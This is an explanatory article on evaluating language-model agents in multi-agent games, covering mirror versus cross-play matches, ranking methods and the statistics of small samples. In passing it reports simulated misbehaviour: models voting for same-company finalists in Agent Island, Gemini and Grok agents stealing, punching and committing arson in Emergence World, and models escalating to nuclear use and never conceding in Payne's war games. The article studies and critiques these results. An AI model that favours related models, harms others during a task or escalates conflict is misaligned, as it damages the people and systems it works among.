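| El Farol Bar | 1 Claude, 4 Llama | Claude 0.71, Llama 0.01 | 1.51 |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 1 Claude, 4 Llama | Claude 1.15, Llama 2.05 | 2.38 |

In Weakest Link, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5. The payoff is three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice the player's own. Claude copies chose 5 every time, and replacing one of five GPTs with Claude improved the group's result. Llama did much better than GPT in mirror groups, but replacing one of the five GPTs with Llama appears to have lowered the group's result from 0.62 to 0.24. The paper gives no confidence intervals for the mixed groups, so this fall could be due to chance.

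In El Farol Bar, going out pays 10 if no more than two of the five players go and −5 if more do. Staying at home pays nothing. Llama copies almost always stayed at home, which avoided losses but gave up the payoff from going out. A lone Claude playing with Llamas could go out alone, and it earned an average of 7.40 while leaving them no worse off. The gap in payoffs reflects the benefit of adding a different player when identical players all make the same choice, not exploitation of the Llamas.

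The fishing game, the Tragedy of the Commons, gave a similar result. The lake collapses only if the group catches more than three fish per player. When all the players were Llama copies, they earned about two fish each. A single Claude playing with Llamas took more than three without reducing the Llamas' earnings.

The paper is inconsistent about the size of these gaps. In the conference abstract, Shi and colleagues mention gaps of up to 5.00 points. In the main text, the gaps in El Farol Bar are below 0.40, but the detailed results include one of 8.51. Some of the models' payoffs also seem to be switched in the detailed results for groups with two minority agents, so the groups with one minority agent are more reliable evidence.

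### Favouring similar models

A mirror match can't show whether a model favours related models over others, because all the players are identical. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) looked for such a preference in 999 games modelled on the television programme *Survivor*.

Seven different models play each game under anonymous labels. In each of five rounds, they talk in private, make speeches to the group, and vote to eliminate one player. The five eliminated players then choose the winner from the two who remain. A player therefore has to survive the votes without alienating the players who will later choose the winner.

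Murphy examined the finals in which the two finalists came from different companies. Voters from the same company as a finalist were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support it than other voters were (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 11.8). The analysis allowed for how popular each company's finalists were in general.

| Finalist's company | Extra support from same-company voters (percentage points) | *p*-value |
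|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | +15.7 | below 0.001 |
| Google | +10.4 | 0.127 |
| xAI | +7.5 | 0.124 |
| Anthropic | +3.7 | 0.178 |

Murphy describes the preference as concentrated among OpenAI, Google and xAI finalists, but only OpenAI's result is statistically significant by the usual threshold of *p* < 0.05. The *p*-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if there were no real effect. The data don't show whether Google and xAI models have a stronger preference than Anthropic models.

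If a final is even and the five voters decide independently, one vote decides the result only when the other four split two to two, which happens 6/16 = 37.5% of the time. An extra 8.3 points of support from one voter therefore raises the finalist's chance of winning by about 3 points, and OpenAI's 15.7 raises it by about 6. A company with many models in the pool benefits more often, and OpenAI had 11 of the 49.

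Because the players were anonymous, the preference probably doesn't come from recognising a company's name. Models from the same company may write in a similar style, find similar arguments convincing, or form alliances more easily in the private conversations. Part of the apparent preference may instead reflect the finalist's strength. An OpenAI finalist with OpenAI voters in the jury has outlasted other OpenAI models, which were among the strongest in the pool, so it may be unusually good and attract more votes from everyone. Comparing how different jurors voted in the same final would test this.

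No model ever met its own copy, so the study shows a preference between relatives and leaves open how a model would treat an exact copy. It does cast doubt on rankings that ignore pairings. Murphy gives each model *i* a skill λ*ᵢ* and assumes that its chance of winning is

λ*ᵢ* / (sum of the λs of all seven players)

Under this formula, the other players matter only through their total skill. Murphy acknowledges that the voting results cast doubt on this assumption, since a finalist's chances seem to depend on who is on the jury.

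The preference may not appear in other games. In *Among Us*, Mirakhor found that win rates changed only slightly when the impostors and the crew came from the same company. Incentives may explain the difference, since crew members who go easy on an impostor are likely to lose, while favoritism can't hurt the eliminated players in *Agent Island*.

### When mirror results are enough

These failures matter much less if the copies will only work with each other. A company might divide a large research task among fifty copies of one model, all with the same scaffold. A mirror match then tests the arrangement the company will use. If the model were Llama, its losses to GPT in the Diner's Dilemma would be irrelevant, and the relevant result would be the 2.99 it got with its own copies.

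Few deployments stay this uniform, though. If the company upgrades its agents in stages, old and new versions will work side by side. Agents that buy, sell or negotiate will also meet agents from other companies. In both cases the company needs cross-play results, even if its agents interact mostly with copies of themselves.

Mirror results can also roughly predict mixed play when the mixed result falls between the models' mirror results. This happened in Hanabi and in 9 of the 12 Weakest Link groups with one minority agent. It also happened in the fishery of Curvo and colleagues, where one GPT-4o-mini lowered the efficiency of a DeepSeek group without destroying it.

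The range between two mirror averages can still be too wide to be useful. In Weakest Link, the mirror averages were 5.00 for Claude and 0.62 for GPT. If each player contributed equally, a group with one Claude and four GPTs would average 0.62 + 4.38/5 = 1.50. The actual average was 1.51 when Claude announced first, but only 0.79 when it announced last. Claude may have encouraged the others to aim higher by speaking first. The mirror groups couldn't show this because every announcement came from the same model.

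## Adding matches between different models

With K models and two seats, a study needs K mirror cells but K(K − 1) cross-play cells, because each model can take seat 1 against any of the other K − 1. Zhu and colleagues' 13 models give 13 mirror cells and 156 cross-play cells. At 20 runs per mirror cell and 6 per cross-play cell, one scenario needs 260 mirror runs and 936 cross-play runs. A fourteenth model would add 20 mirror runs and 156 cross-play runs.

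With six runs per pairing and 24 pairings per model, each model takes part in 144 runs per scenario. This gives a reasonable estimate of a model's average against the whole pool, but six runs give a poor estimate of its result against any single opponent.

### Choosing which pairings to run

The number of combinations grows much faster in larger groups. Ignoring seat order, five models can fill six seats in 210 ways. Only five of these are mirror matches, and few questions require running all the other 205.

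| Design for five models and six seats | Mixed groups | Runs, at ten per group |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible mixture | 205 | 2,050 |
| Every pair of models, in every proportion | 50 | 500 |
| One copy of each model among five copies of each other model | 20 | 200 |
| One copy of each of four new models among five copies of the current one | 4 | 40 |

Replacing the model in one seat at a time shows what happens when a single user switches models or a single outsider joins, but it can miss a threshold in the number of outsiders. In Curvo and colleagues' fishery, a group of DeepSeek agents survived the full year with one GPT-4o-mini but only about half of it with two. Varying the share of each model reveals such thresholds. In a group of six, testing one, three and five outsiders would often be enough to locate them roughly.

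If the evaluator knows whom an agent will meet, the cheapest design is to run only those pairings and weight them by how often they will occur. In the invented example from earlier, a player in seat 1 produced a joint surplus of 90 with model A or 60 with model B if it was an A, and 62 or 70 if it was a B. Let *w* be the share of its partners that are As. Choosing A for seat 1 is better when

90*w* + 60(1 − *w*) > 62*w* + 70(1 − *w*), which means *w* > 10/38, or about 26%

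So the evaluator needs only a rough idea of the partners to make a recommendation.

Letting one model represent its family, or one game represent the rest, saves runs but is risky. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) paired ten open models with one another in five short games. Llama 3.3 70B had the best average in a game about two firms choosing how much to produce, but the second-worst in Chicken, where each player either swerves or dares the other to swerve. Granite 4.1 8B dared in 96% of its Chicken rounds, while the 3B and 30B versions never did.

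### Turning shares into a ranking

Zhu and colleagues rank their models by fitting a statistical model to the share of the surplus that goes to the player in a scenario's first role. It begins with a sum:

η = (θ*ᵢ* − θ*ⱼ*) + γ*x* + φ*ₛ*

Here θ*ᵢ* is the skill of the model in the first role and θ*ⱼ* is the skill of its opponent. The first-speaker effect is γ, and *x* is +1 if the first role speaks first and −1 if it speaks second. The last term, φ*ₛ*, is the advantage that scenario *s* gives to the first role. A logistic function then converts the sum into an expected share:

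μ = 1 / (1 + e^(−η))

A sum of 0 gives an expected share of 50%, and a sum of 1 gives 73%.

In Service Quote, one of the three cross-play scenarios, a homeowner and a contractor haggle over a price. Without the scaffold, the fitted role advantage was 0.477 and the first-speaker effect was −0.158, so speaking first was a disadvantage. The skill gap between GPT-5 and ERNIE 4.5, the best and worst models in this scenario, was 1.01. These values imply the following expected shares for the first role.

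| First role against second role | First role speaks first | First role speaks second |
|---|---|---|
| Two equally skilled models | 58% | 65% |
| GPT-5 against ERNIE 4.5 | 79% | 84% |
| ERNIE 4.5 against GPT-5 | 33% | 41% |

The seat affects the result almost as much as a large difference in skill, so a ranking based on matches with unbalanced seats could easily be wrong. When Zhu and colleagues included terms for role and first speaker, the mean squared error of their predictions for held-out runs fell by 16%.

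The ranking model uses a Beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1, to describe how individual runs vary around the expected share μ. With precision κ, the standard deviation of the share is √(μ(1 − μ)/(1 + κ)). For an even match, that is about 14 percentage points in Service Quote and 28 in Hire Talent, a negotiation over a job offer. In Hire Talent, a 90–10 split between equals is therefore almost as likely as an even one.

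The fit uses all the runs at once, so the order of the matches doesn't affect the ranking. This is an advantage over Elo, the chess rating system that adjusts players' scores after every game.

GPT-5 ranked first across the three scenarios combined, with a skill of 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.32) relative to Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose skill the researchers fixed at zero. That corresponds to a share of about 56% against Gemini 2.5 Flash in balanced seats. The overall ranking doesn't show the large differences between scenarios. The third scenario, IP License, is about the terms for licensing an invention.

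| Model, without scaffold | Overall rank | Service Quote | Hire Talent | IP License |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7 | 7 | 2 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| o4-mini, high setting | 12 | 8 | 13 | 13 |

Many neighbouring ranks are statistically indistinguishable, but the change in Claude Opus 4.5's performance between Hire Talent and Service Quote is too large to be explained by chance. Its skill relative to Gemini 2.5 Flash was +0.68 in Hire Talent (0.43 to 0.93) and −0.32 in Service Quote (−0.44 to −0.20). Its overall rank and its success with job offers are therefore poor guides for a user who needs an agent to haggle over prices.

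Gemini 2.5 Flash finished fourth overall, although it had the lowest efficiency of all 13 models in mirror matches. The difference may not be due to the pairing, because the mirror matches measured the total surplus in one scenario, while the ranking measures shares in three others. A model may be good at claiming value and bad at creating it. A larger share can also be worth less than a smaller one. For example, 60% of the surplus from a deal with 60% efficiency is 36% of the achievable total, while half of the surplus at 90% efficiency is 45%.

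In a second set of matches with the scaffold, GPT-5 again ranked first, and ERNIE 4.5 rose from twelfth to seventh in the two scenarios with several issues. This means that ERNIE gained more from the scaffold than its rivals did, but a change in rank does not show whether the scaffold made the deals better.

### When no single score works

The ranking model has one skill term per model and no pairing effect. Suppose that, in balanced seats, A gets 70% of the surplus against B, B gets 70% against C, and C gets 70% against A. This could happen if A bluffs and B gives in to bluffs, while C calls every bluff but loses to B's patient bargaining. (These numbers are invented.)

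To predict the first two results, the ranking model needs a skill gap of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 between A and B and between B and C. The gap between A and C would then be 1.69, so A should get 84% against C, but it gets 30%. The best compromise is to give all three models the same skill and predict 50% for every match, which matches each model's average but is off by 20 points for every pairing. Mirror matches wouldn't reveal the problem either, since each model averages 50% against its own copy.

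The averages also depend on which other models are in the pool. If a near-identical version of C joins and draws with the original, B now beats two opponents and A loses to two. B's average rises to 57%, C stays at 50% and A falls to 43%, although no model plays differently.

*Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar weakness in Elo leaderboards based on users' prompts. In the paper's simulation, developers who tried to maximise their Elo scores produced models that specialised in whatever skill was most common among the initial prompts. The paper proposes treating evaluation as a game in which the players choose models and prompts. Each model's rating is what a player would gain by switching to it when everyone else plays an equilibrium strategy. Near-copies share the weight that one of them would have had alone.

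In the invented cycle, an equilibrium player would choose A, B and C a third of the time each. Adding the second version of C would split C's third between the two versions, and all the models would remain tied. This removes the distortion from duplicates, but a tie doesn't help someone whose agent will mostly meet B and who should therefore choose A. An evaluator can give such a user the full table of pairings alongside the scores. Comparing each pairing's average with the ranking model's prediction also shows where pairing effects may be large, and those pairings are the best ones to run more times.

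### From six copies to mixed groups

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, used the same game to test five models in mirror matches, in matches with scripted partners, in mixed groups and in a simulated population. Readers can therefore see which conclusions from the mirror matches also held in the other settings.

In the game, six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, they privately put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, then see what everyone contributed. If the pool reaches 120 by the end, all players keep what they have left. If it doesn't, they all lose everything with probability *p*.

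An equal split of the target costs each player 20 units and leaves 20. If nobody contributes, each player expects to keep 40(1 − *p*). Reaching the target is therefore better for the group when

20 > 40(1 − *p*), which means *p* > ½

Six copies of each model played ten games at each of 11 risk levels from 0 to 100%, for a total of 550 games. The table shows expected payoffs, averaged over all the risk levels. The best possible average is 25.5.

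| Model | Games that reached the target | Contribution per player at zero risk | Payoff per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70% | 0.0 | 19.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 20.9 | 18.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 18.0 | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 37.4 | 5.0 |

Gemini's copies contributed about 20 units at every risk level, including zero, where contributing is a waste. An evaluator who tested only a high risk would have seen them do exactly what was best for the group. Haiku and Qwen also contributed about the same amount at every level, and Luna stopped contributing only when the risk was zero. Strong risk aversion could explain contributing 20 units to avoid a 10% chance of losing everything, but it can't explain contributing when there is no risk.

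The success rate was misleading in other ways. Grok's groups always reached the target, on average before the end of the seventh round, and then kept contributing until they had little left. Qwen's copies contributed 2 units in almost every round and then nothing in the last, so they nearly always fell just short.

Some of this behaviour came from the prompt, which said that the group "must" reach the target and never stated what the players should try to achieve. When a reworded prompt told the players that only their own cash mattered, Haiku's contribution at zero risk fell from 20.9 to 0.3 units and Gemini's from 20.0 to 1.4. Both still contributed about 20 when the risk was 10%. Qwen's failure depended even more on the wording. Without two phrases that hinted at an equal split, its copies contributed far more and reached the target every time.

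### Scripted partners

Next, the researchers put one copy of a model in a group with five scripted players. The scripts either contributed a fixed amount (0, 2 or 4) every time or copied the group's recent average. Because the partners' behaviour was known, the researchers could calculate the best response exactly. The best response is to contribute nothing if the partners always contribute 0, because the target is out of reach, and also if they always contribute 4, because the group reaches it anyway.

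No model did this consistently. The models played optimally in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 the best response was 20 units, the amount most of them contributed by habit. Their success in mirror matches is therefore weak evidence that they can work out the best response to a situation.

A model that hasn't been told its partners are scripted might reasonably contribute at first to see how they respond. Contributions after the outcome is certain are harder to justify. With partners who always contributed 4, Grok put in another 16.2 units on average after the pool had reached the target, and Qwen put in 8.1. The other three models put in about 1 unit or less. The prompt didn't show the running total, so Grok and Qwen may have failed to add up the contributions.

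The scripted games also showed that the models reacted to other players rather than following a fixed rule, which had been hard to see in matches between identical copies. For every model except Grok, the type of partner accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions with the three fixed-amount scripts, while risk accounted for at most 5%.

### Mixed groups

The researchers then combined every pair of models in every proportion at three risk levels, for 1,500 games in all. Gemini had reached the target in every mirror match. When one Qwen replaced a Gemini, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games.

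Five copies of Gemini contribute 20 units each and a Qwen that skips the last round contributes 18, so the total is 118, two short of the 120 needed. Copies of Haiku contribute about 21 each, which seemed slightly wasteful in mirror matches. But when five of them play with the same Qwen, they contribute about 105 in total, which is enough to make up for the round Qwen skips and still reach 120.

Grok had the worst payoff in mirror matches, but it was the model that a group of Qwens most needed. Five Qwens contribute about 90 units and need 30 more from the sixth player. Grok often contributes that much, so replacing one Qwen with a Grok made most of these groups succeed. Grok still earned less than its partners, because the player who contributes less in a game ends up with more, unless everyone loses everything.

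Each model's copies sat in adjacent positions, and the arrangement was the same for all ten games in a cell. The arrangements varied between cells, but seat position could still have affected individual comparisons.

### Letting successful models spread

The last stage was a simulation based on the payoffs from the earlier games. It imagines a population whose members each use one of the models and play in groups of six. From time to time, one member compares its average payoff with another's and may copy the other's model. The probability of copying is

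1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

where Δ is how much more the other member earns. A lead of 1 unit gives a 73% chance of being copied, and a lead of 3 units gives 95%. Occasionally a newcomer with a different model arrives, and its model either takes over the population or disappears before the next newcomer comes. The result is the share of time that each model dominates in the long run.

In a population of six, where everyone plays in the same group, Qwen dominated longest. At a risk of 90%, weighting the models' mirror success rates by how long each one dominated gave a 47% chance of reaching the target, compared with 76% when all five models had equal weight. In a population of 30, Gemini dominated at risks of 50% and 90%, and Qwen still dominated at 10%.

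To see why in a simplified case, suppose one Qwen joins a population of Geminis, and any group that includes it misses the target. The Qwen contributes 18 units and keeps 22(1 − *p*) on average. A Gemini in the same group keeps 20(1 − *p*) on average, and a Gemini in any other group keeps 20. In a population of *N*, each Gemini has a 5/(*N* − 1) chance of being in the Qwen's group.

| Risk | Qwen's payoff | Gemini's, population of 6 | Gemini's, population of 7 | Gemini's, population of 30 |
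|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19.8 | 18.0 | 18.3 | 19.7 |
| 50% | 11.0 | 10.0 | 11.7 | 18.3 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 16.9 |

In a population of six, every Gemini suffers from Qwen's shortfall and Qwen contributes less, so Qwen always comes out ahead. With one more member, some Geminis play without Qwen, and at the two higher risks their average overtakes Qwen's. At 10%, missing the target does so little harm that Qwen keeps a narrow lead. In the full simulation, the change also came at a population of seven or eight.

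The same models dominated when Huynh and colleagues resampled the games or made members more likely to copy higher earners. The dominant models sometimes changed when the researchers made copying less likely or removed one of the five models, so adding a sixth could also change which model spreads.

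## How sure a given number of runs can make us

In the ten-round game of Huynh and colleagues, six copies of a model make 60 contributions, but the group reaches or misses its target only once. Ten games contain 600 contributions but only ten outcomes, and for most questions about the model the sample size is ten.

### What counts as one observation

The usual formulas for uncertainty assume that observations are independent, meaning that a lucky result in one doesn't make a lucky result in the next more likely. Separate runs are usually independent, although runs from the same starting position can resemble one another. Turns, messages and players within a run aren't independent, because an early threat or generous offer influences what follows.

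Suppose a study has *k* runs with *m* measurements in each, and two measurements from the same run have a correlation of ρ. Together they carry about as much information about the average as

*km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent measurements. Ten players in a single run count as ten observations if ρ is 0, as 1.8 if ρ is 0.5, and as one if ρ is 1. A single run can't show which of these applies, because estimating ρ requires comparing the variation within runs with the variation between them.

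In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five copies of a simulated town for 15 days, with ten agents in each. The agents had to earn energy to stay alive, could propose and vote on laws, and had more than 120 tools, including some for punching, stealing and arson. In each of four towns, a different model controlled all ten agents, which made the town a mirror match with ten seats. The fifth town mixed the four models. The crime counts below come from a blog post by the developer, Emergence AI, also titled *Emergence World*.

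| Model in the town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10, all dead in about four days | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10, all dead within seven days | 2 |
| All four models | 3 of 10 | 352 |

Each Claude agent's survival depended on the others, because the agents could give each other credits, attack each other and vote to remove each other. The developers told the magazine Shaastra that their big finding was the cascading effect of one agent's action on the rest. If that is right, ρ is high, and the town's ten surviving agents should be counted together as one observation.

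Akkil and colleagues say they ran each town configuration "several times" and saw the same general pattern each time, though the numbers varied. They don't say how many runs they did, and they publish figures from one representative run of each configuration. They also say that they make no statistical claims about how the models rank. Some press coverage omitted this caution. Fortune (2026) gave the single-run figures as the outcome for each model, and SAN, a news site, described the five towns without mentioning the other runs.

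The paper's rates per action look more precise than they are. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town and in 0.4% in the mixed town, which the paper takes as a sign that better-behaved neighbours restrained them. The rates come from thousands of actions, but the comparison is between only two towns.

A town's crime total can depend heavily on a few agents. In the mixed town, two of the three Gemini agents, Mira and Flora, committed 216 of the 237 violations, and the third committed three. (The blog post's total for this town is 352, and neither document explains the difference.) Mira and Flora had labelled each other as romantic partners, and SAN reports that they reinforced each other's behaviour as the town fell apart. If the two never became close in a repeat run, the total might be far lower. The widely reported finding that Claude agents turn to crime when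 they live among agents that commit it also depends on very few events: three criminal acts, all by the same agent, in 8,168 actions.

### The exact interval for a proportion

Many outcomes of a run are yes-or-no, such as whether the town survived or the fishery collapsed. If the outcome occurred in *x* of *n* independent runs, the exact 95% interval (the Clopper–Pearson interval) gives the range of true rates that fit this result. Its lower limit is the rate at which *x* or more occurrences would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper limit is the rate at which *x* or fewer would.

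When the outcome occurred in every run, the upper limit is 100%. The lower limit is the rate *p* for which

*pⁿ* = 0.025, which means *p* = 0.025^(1/*n*)

With one run, *p* is 2.5%. With three, it is the cube root of 0.025, or 29%. When the outcome never occurred, the same calculation in reverse gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*).

| Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
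| 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% |
| 5 of 5 | 48% to 100% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |
| 20 of 20 | 83% to 100% |
| 10 of 20 | 27% to 73% |
| 0 of 16 | 0% to 21% |

The first row applies to the published Claude town. A model whose towns survived only one time in twenty could have produced that result. If "several" runs meant three and all ten agents survived each time, the second row would apply; if it meant five, the third would. Stating the number of repeats would therefore have made the published result considerably stronger without any more runs.

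The last row is the "alliance bank" count from the So Long Sucker mirror matches. It is easy to read too much into a count of zero. For reasonably large *n*, the upper limit after zero occurrences is roughly 3.7/*n*, so a hundred runs without a case still allow a rate of almost 4%. To show that a behaviour occurs in fewer than 1% of runs, an evaluator needs about 370 runs without a case.

The simpler formula in many textbooks fails badly here. It takes the observed proportion *p̂* and adds and subtracts 1.96√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*). After three successes in three runs, *p̂* is 1, the square root is zero, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The exact interval is often a little wider than necessary, but with only a few runs that is safer than being too narrow.

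### Telling two models apart

Comparing two models takes more runs than describing one, because both rates are uncertain. Suppose model A's copies reach a deal in 14 of 20 runs (70%) and model B's in 10 of 20 (50%). Fisher's exact test takes the 24 deals and 16 failures, considers every way of dividing them at random into two groups of 20, and adds up the probabilities of the splits that are no more likely than the observed one. The result is *p* = 0.33, so a gap at least this large would turn up about a third of the time even if both models were equally likely to reach a deal.

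A study's power is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For a power of 80% at the usual significance level of 5%, the number of runs per model is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*_A(1 − *p*_A) + *p*_B(1 − *p*_B)] / (*p*_A − *p*_B)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For true rates of 70% and 50%, this gives

*n* = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.25) / 0.04 ≈ 90

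| True rates | Runs per model for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 50% and 90% | about 17 |
| 50% and 80% | about 36 |
| 50% and 70% | about 90 |
| 80% and 90% | about 196 |
| 50% and 60% | about 384 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. The formula is an approximation, and Fisher's test, which is stricter, needs around 100 runs per model to tell 50% from 70%. With 20 runs per model, the formula gives a power of about 26%, so a study of that size would miss the difference about three times in four. Any significant difference it did find would probably be larger than the true one, since only a large gap reaches significance with so few runs.

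Small studies can reveal large differences. If all three towns run by one model survive and all three run by another die, Fisher's exact test gives *p* = 0.10. With four towns per model, *p* falls to 0.03, and with five, to 0.008.

### Intervals for averages

For an outcome such as surplus or months of survival, the evaluator usually reports an average. With *n* independent runs, an average of *x̄* and a standard deviation of *s*, the 95% confidence interval is

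*x̄* ± *t* × *s*/√*n*

The multiplier *t* allows for *s* being an estimate. It is 12.7 for two runs, 4.3 for three, 2.8 for five, 2.3 for ten and 2.1 for twenty, and it approaches 1.96 as the number of runs grows. In Zhu and colleagues' job-offer exercise, 23 pairs of students averaged 87.4%, with a standard deviation of 8.5 points. The multiplier for 23 pairs is 2.07, so the margin is 2.07 × 8.5/√23 = 3.7 points, and the interval runs from 83.7% to 91.1%.

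The formula works if the results of individual runs form a single, fairly symmetrical cluster, or if there are enough runs for the irregularities to average out. Games between agents often meet neither condition. In one of the mixed groups in Curvo and colleagues' fishery simulation, three runs gave an average survival of 6.3 months with a standard deviation of 4.9. The formula turns this into an interval from −5.9 to 18.5 months, although survival can't be negative and the simulation stops after 12. The published figures fit runs of 12, 4 and 3 months, which means that one group lasted the whole year, two failed early, and none survived for close to the average of 6.3 months.

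Identical results cause the opposite problem. Groups made up entirely of DeepSeek-V3 lasted 12 months in every run, so the standard deviation was zero and the formula gives an interval of zero width. In both cases, it is better to report how many runs survived, with an exact interval, and to list the individual results. If three runs out of three survive, the exact interval still includes true survival rates as low as 29%.

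The common rule of thumb that 30 runs are enough for the formula can fail when a rare outcome would change the average a lot. If a negotiation collapses disastrously 2% of the time, 30 runs have a 55% chance of including no collapse, and the average and its interval will then be too optimistic. Resampling the observed runs, as Shadarevian and colleagues did with their card games, doesn't help, because an event that never occurred in the data can't appear in the resampled data.

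### Twenty-one nuclear crises

These problems all arise in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study that attracted a great deal of attention. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both players privately chose from 30 options, from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Territory went to the player who escalated further, and a lead of five points ended the game. Each pair of models met six times, for a total of 18 cross-play games, and each model also played one mirror match.

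The study included only 21 games, which Payne acknowledges in the paper is too few for robust confidence in all its findings. Payne's university, King's College London, announced the study as large-scale, and it is in terms of text, since the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning over 329 turns.

The most quoted result is that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of games. The paper gives only the percentage, but 20 is the only count out of 21 that rounds to 95%, and Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* also gives 20. The exact interval is 76% to 99.9%. The games therefore show that nuclear use was common under these conditions. Payne's description of it as "near-universal" may well be accurate, but a true rate of four games in five would also fit the result.

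Payne counts any action at or above a certain level on the scale as "use", and two of the options above that level are threats to destroy cities. The counts also include the results of simulated accidents, which had a 5% to 15% chance of raising a nuclear-level action by one to three steps. A game could therefore count as "use" even if no model chose to fire a weapon.

The only exception was a mirror match in which two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were "under consideration". All 18 cross-play games and two of the three mirror matches therefore crossed the threshold. The table gives the exact interval for these and other counts from the tournament.

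| Result | Games | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical threshold crossed, cross-play | 18 of 18 | 81% to 100% |
| Tactical threshold crossed, mirror matches | 2 of 3 | 9% to 99% |
| Designated aggressor won, cross-play | 10 of 18 | 31% to 78% |
| Claude won, cross-play | 8 of 12 | 35% to 90% |
| Claude reached full nuclear war | 0 of 13 | 0% to 25% |
| Any model chose to make a concession | 0 of 21 | 0% to 16% |

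The paper calls the aggressor's 56% win rate a modest but consistent advantage, though the interval easily includes no advantage or a disadvantage. The "clear performance hierarchy" among the models is also uncertain. Claude's 5–1 record against Gemini is the most lopsided of the three pairings, but two equal players would produce a record at least that lopsided in 22% of six-game series.

Payne also concludes that Claude had a firm line against full nuclear war. The evidence is that Claude never chose it, repeatedly climbed to the level of threatening cities and stopped there, and explained why in its written reasoning. But Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war only once in its 13 games, and one case against none is no evidence of a difference in rates. GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, both times because an accident raised a lower choice, which could also have happened to Claude.

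The limit we can put on how often the models concede depends on whether we count choices or games. The models made about 650 choices and never picked any of the eight conciliatory options. If those choices were independent, concessions would have to make up less than about 0.6% of choices. But a model that follows a no-concession strategy tends to keep to it for the rest of the game. If we count games instead, there were concessions in none of the 21, which is consistent with a rate of up to 16% of games.

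The same applies to the finding that opponents backed down after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions. Treating the actions as independent gives a margin of about 5 percentage points. But games averaged nearly 13 such actions each, and if responses within a game had a correlation of 0.3, the 268 would be equivalent to only about 59 independent ones, and the margin would be 11 points. For actions above the tactical threshold, the paper gives the rate as 18% in one place and 14% (4 of 28) in another. The paper also suggests that GPT-5.2's nuclear strikes may have worked better than the others', but comparing two successes in seven with two in 21 gives *p* = 0.25 even if every strike is independent.

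### A 3–0 record that became 0–3

Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three games without a deadline, and GPT-5.2 won all three games with one. Payne presents this as a dramatic inversion and as a warning that a model which seems restrained in one setting may be dangerous in another.

To apply Fisher's test, take Claude's three wins and three losses and deal them out at random to the six games. There are 20 ways to choose which three games Claude wins. One puts all the wins in the games without a deadline, and one puts them all in the games with a deadline. The chance of a complete reversal in either direction is therefore

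2/20 = 0.10

Three games per condition can't produce a more extreme result than this one, so the comparison could not have reached the usual 5% threshold. Each model's record against both opponents gives slightly stronger evidence. GPT-5.2 went from 0–4 without a deadline to 6–2 with one, and Claude went from 6–0 to 2–4. Fisher's test gives *p* = 0.06 for each, but the two results aren't independent, because both include the six games between Claude and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 also played Gemini, the weakest player overall, more often with a deadline (five of eight games) than without one (one of four).

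The evidence that GPT-5.2 behaved differently with a deadline is better than the evidence that it won more. Against the other models, it crossed the tactical threshold in one of four games without a deadline and in all eight with one (*p* = 0.02). (The paper gives the first figure as 17%, or one in six, because it counts both copies in the mirror match.) The paper makes dozens of comparisons, and some will look striking by chance, so this *p*-value shouldn't settle the matter. But the change is large, and the model's reasoning explicitly mentions the deadline, so the deadline's effect would be a good hypothesis to test in a new set of games.

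Even with more games, the design couldn't show that the deadline was responsible, because the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories. In one, the player's intelligence services expected a nuclear attack within hours, and in another, defeat meant the overthrow of the government. Payne acknowledges in a footnote that the tournament can't fully separate the time limit from the rest of the scenario. Playing one scenario with and without its deadline would separate them.

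### What one mirror match per model can support

The three mirror matches also used different scenarios. Claude's copies played a rising power and a declining one, and GPT-5.2's copies played a test of alliance leadership. Neither match had a deadline. Gemini's match did, and a footnote places it in a race for mineral deposits, but the footnote quotes Turn 16, while a table in the same paper lists the game as lasting nine turns.

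| Mirror match | Scenario | Turns | First nuclear step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Power transition, no deadline | 7 | Turn 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | Alliance test, no deadline | 40 | Turn 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Apparently the resource race, with deadline | 9 | Turn 1 |

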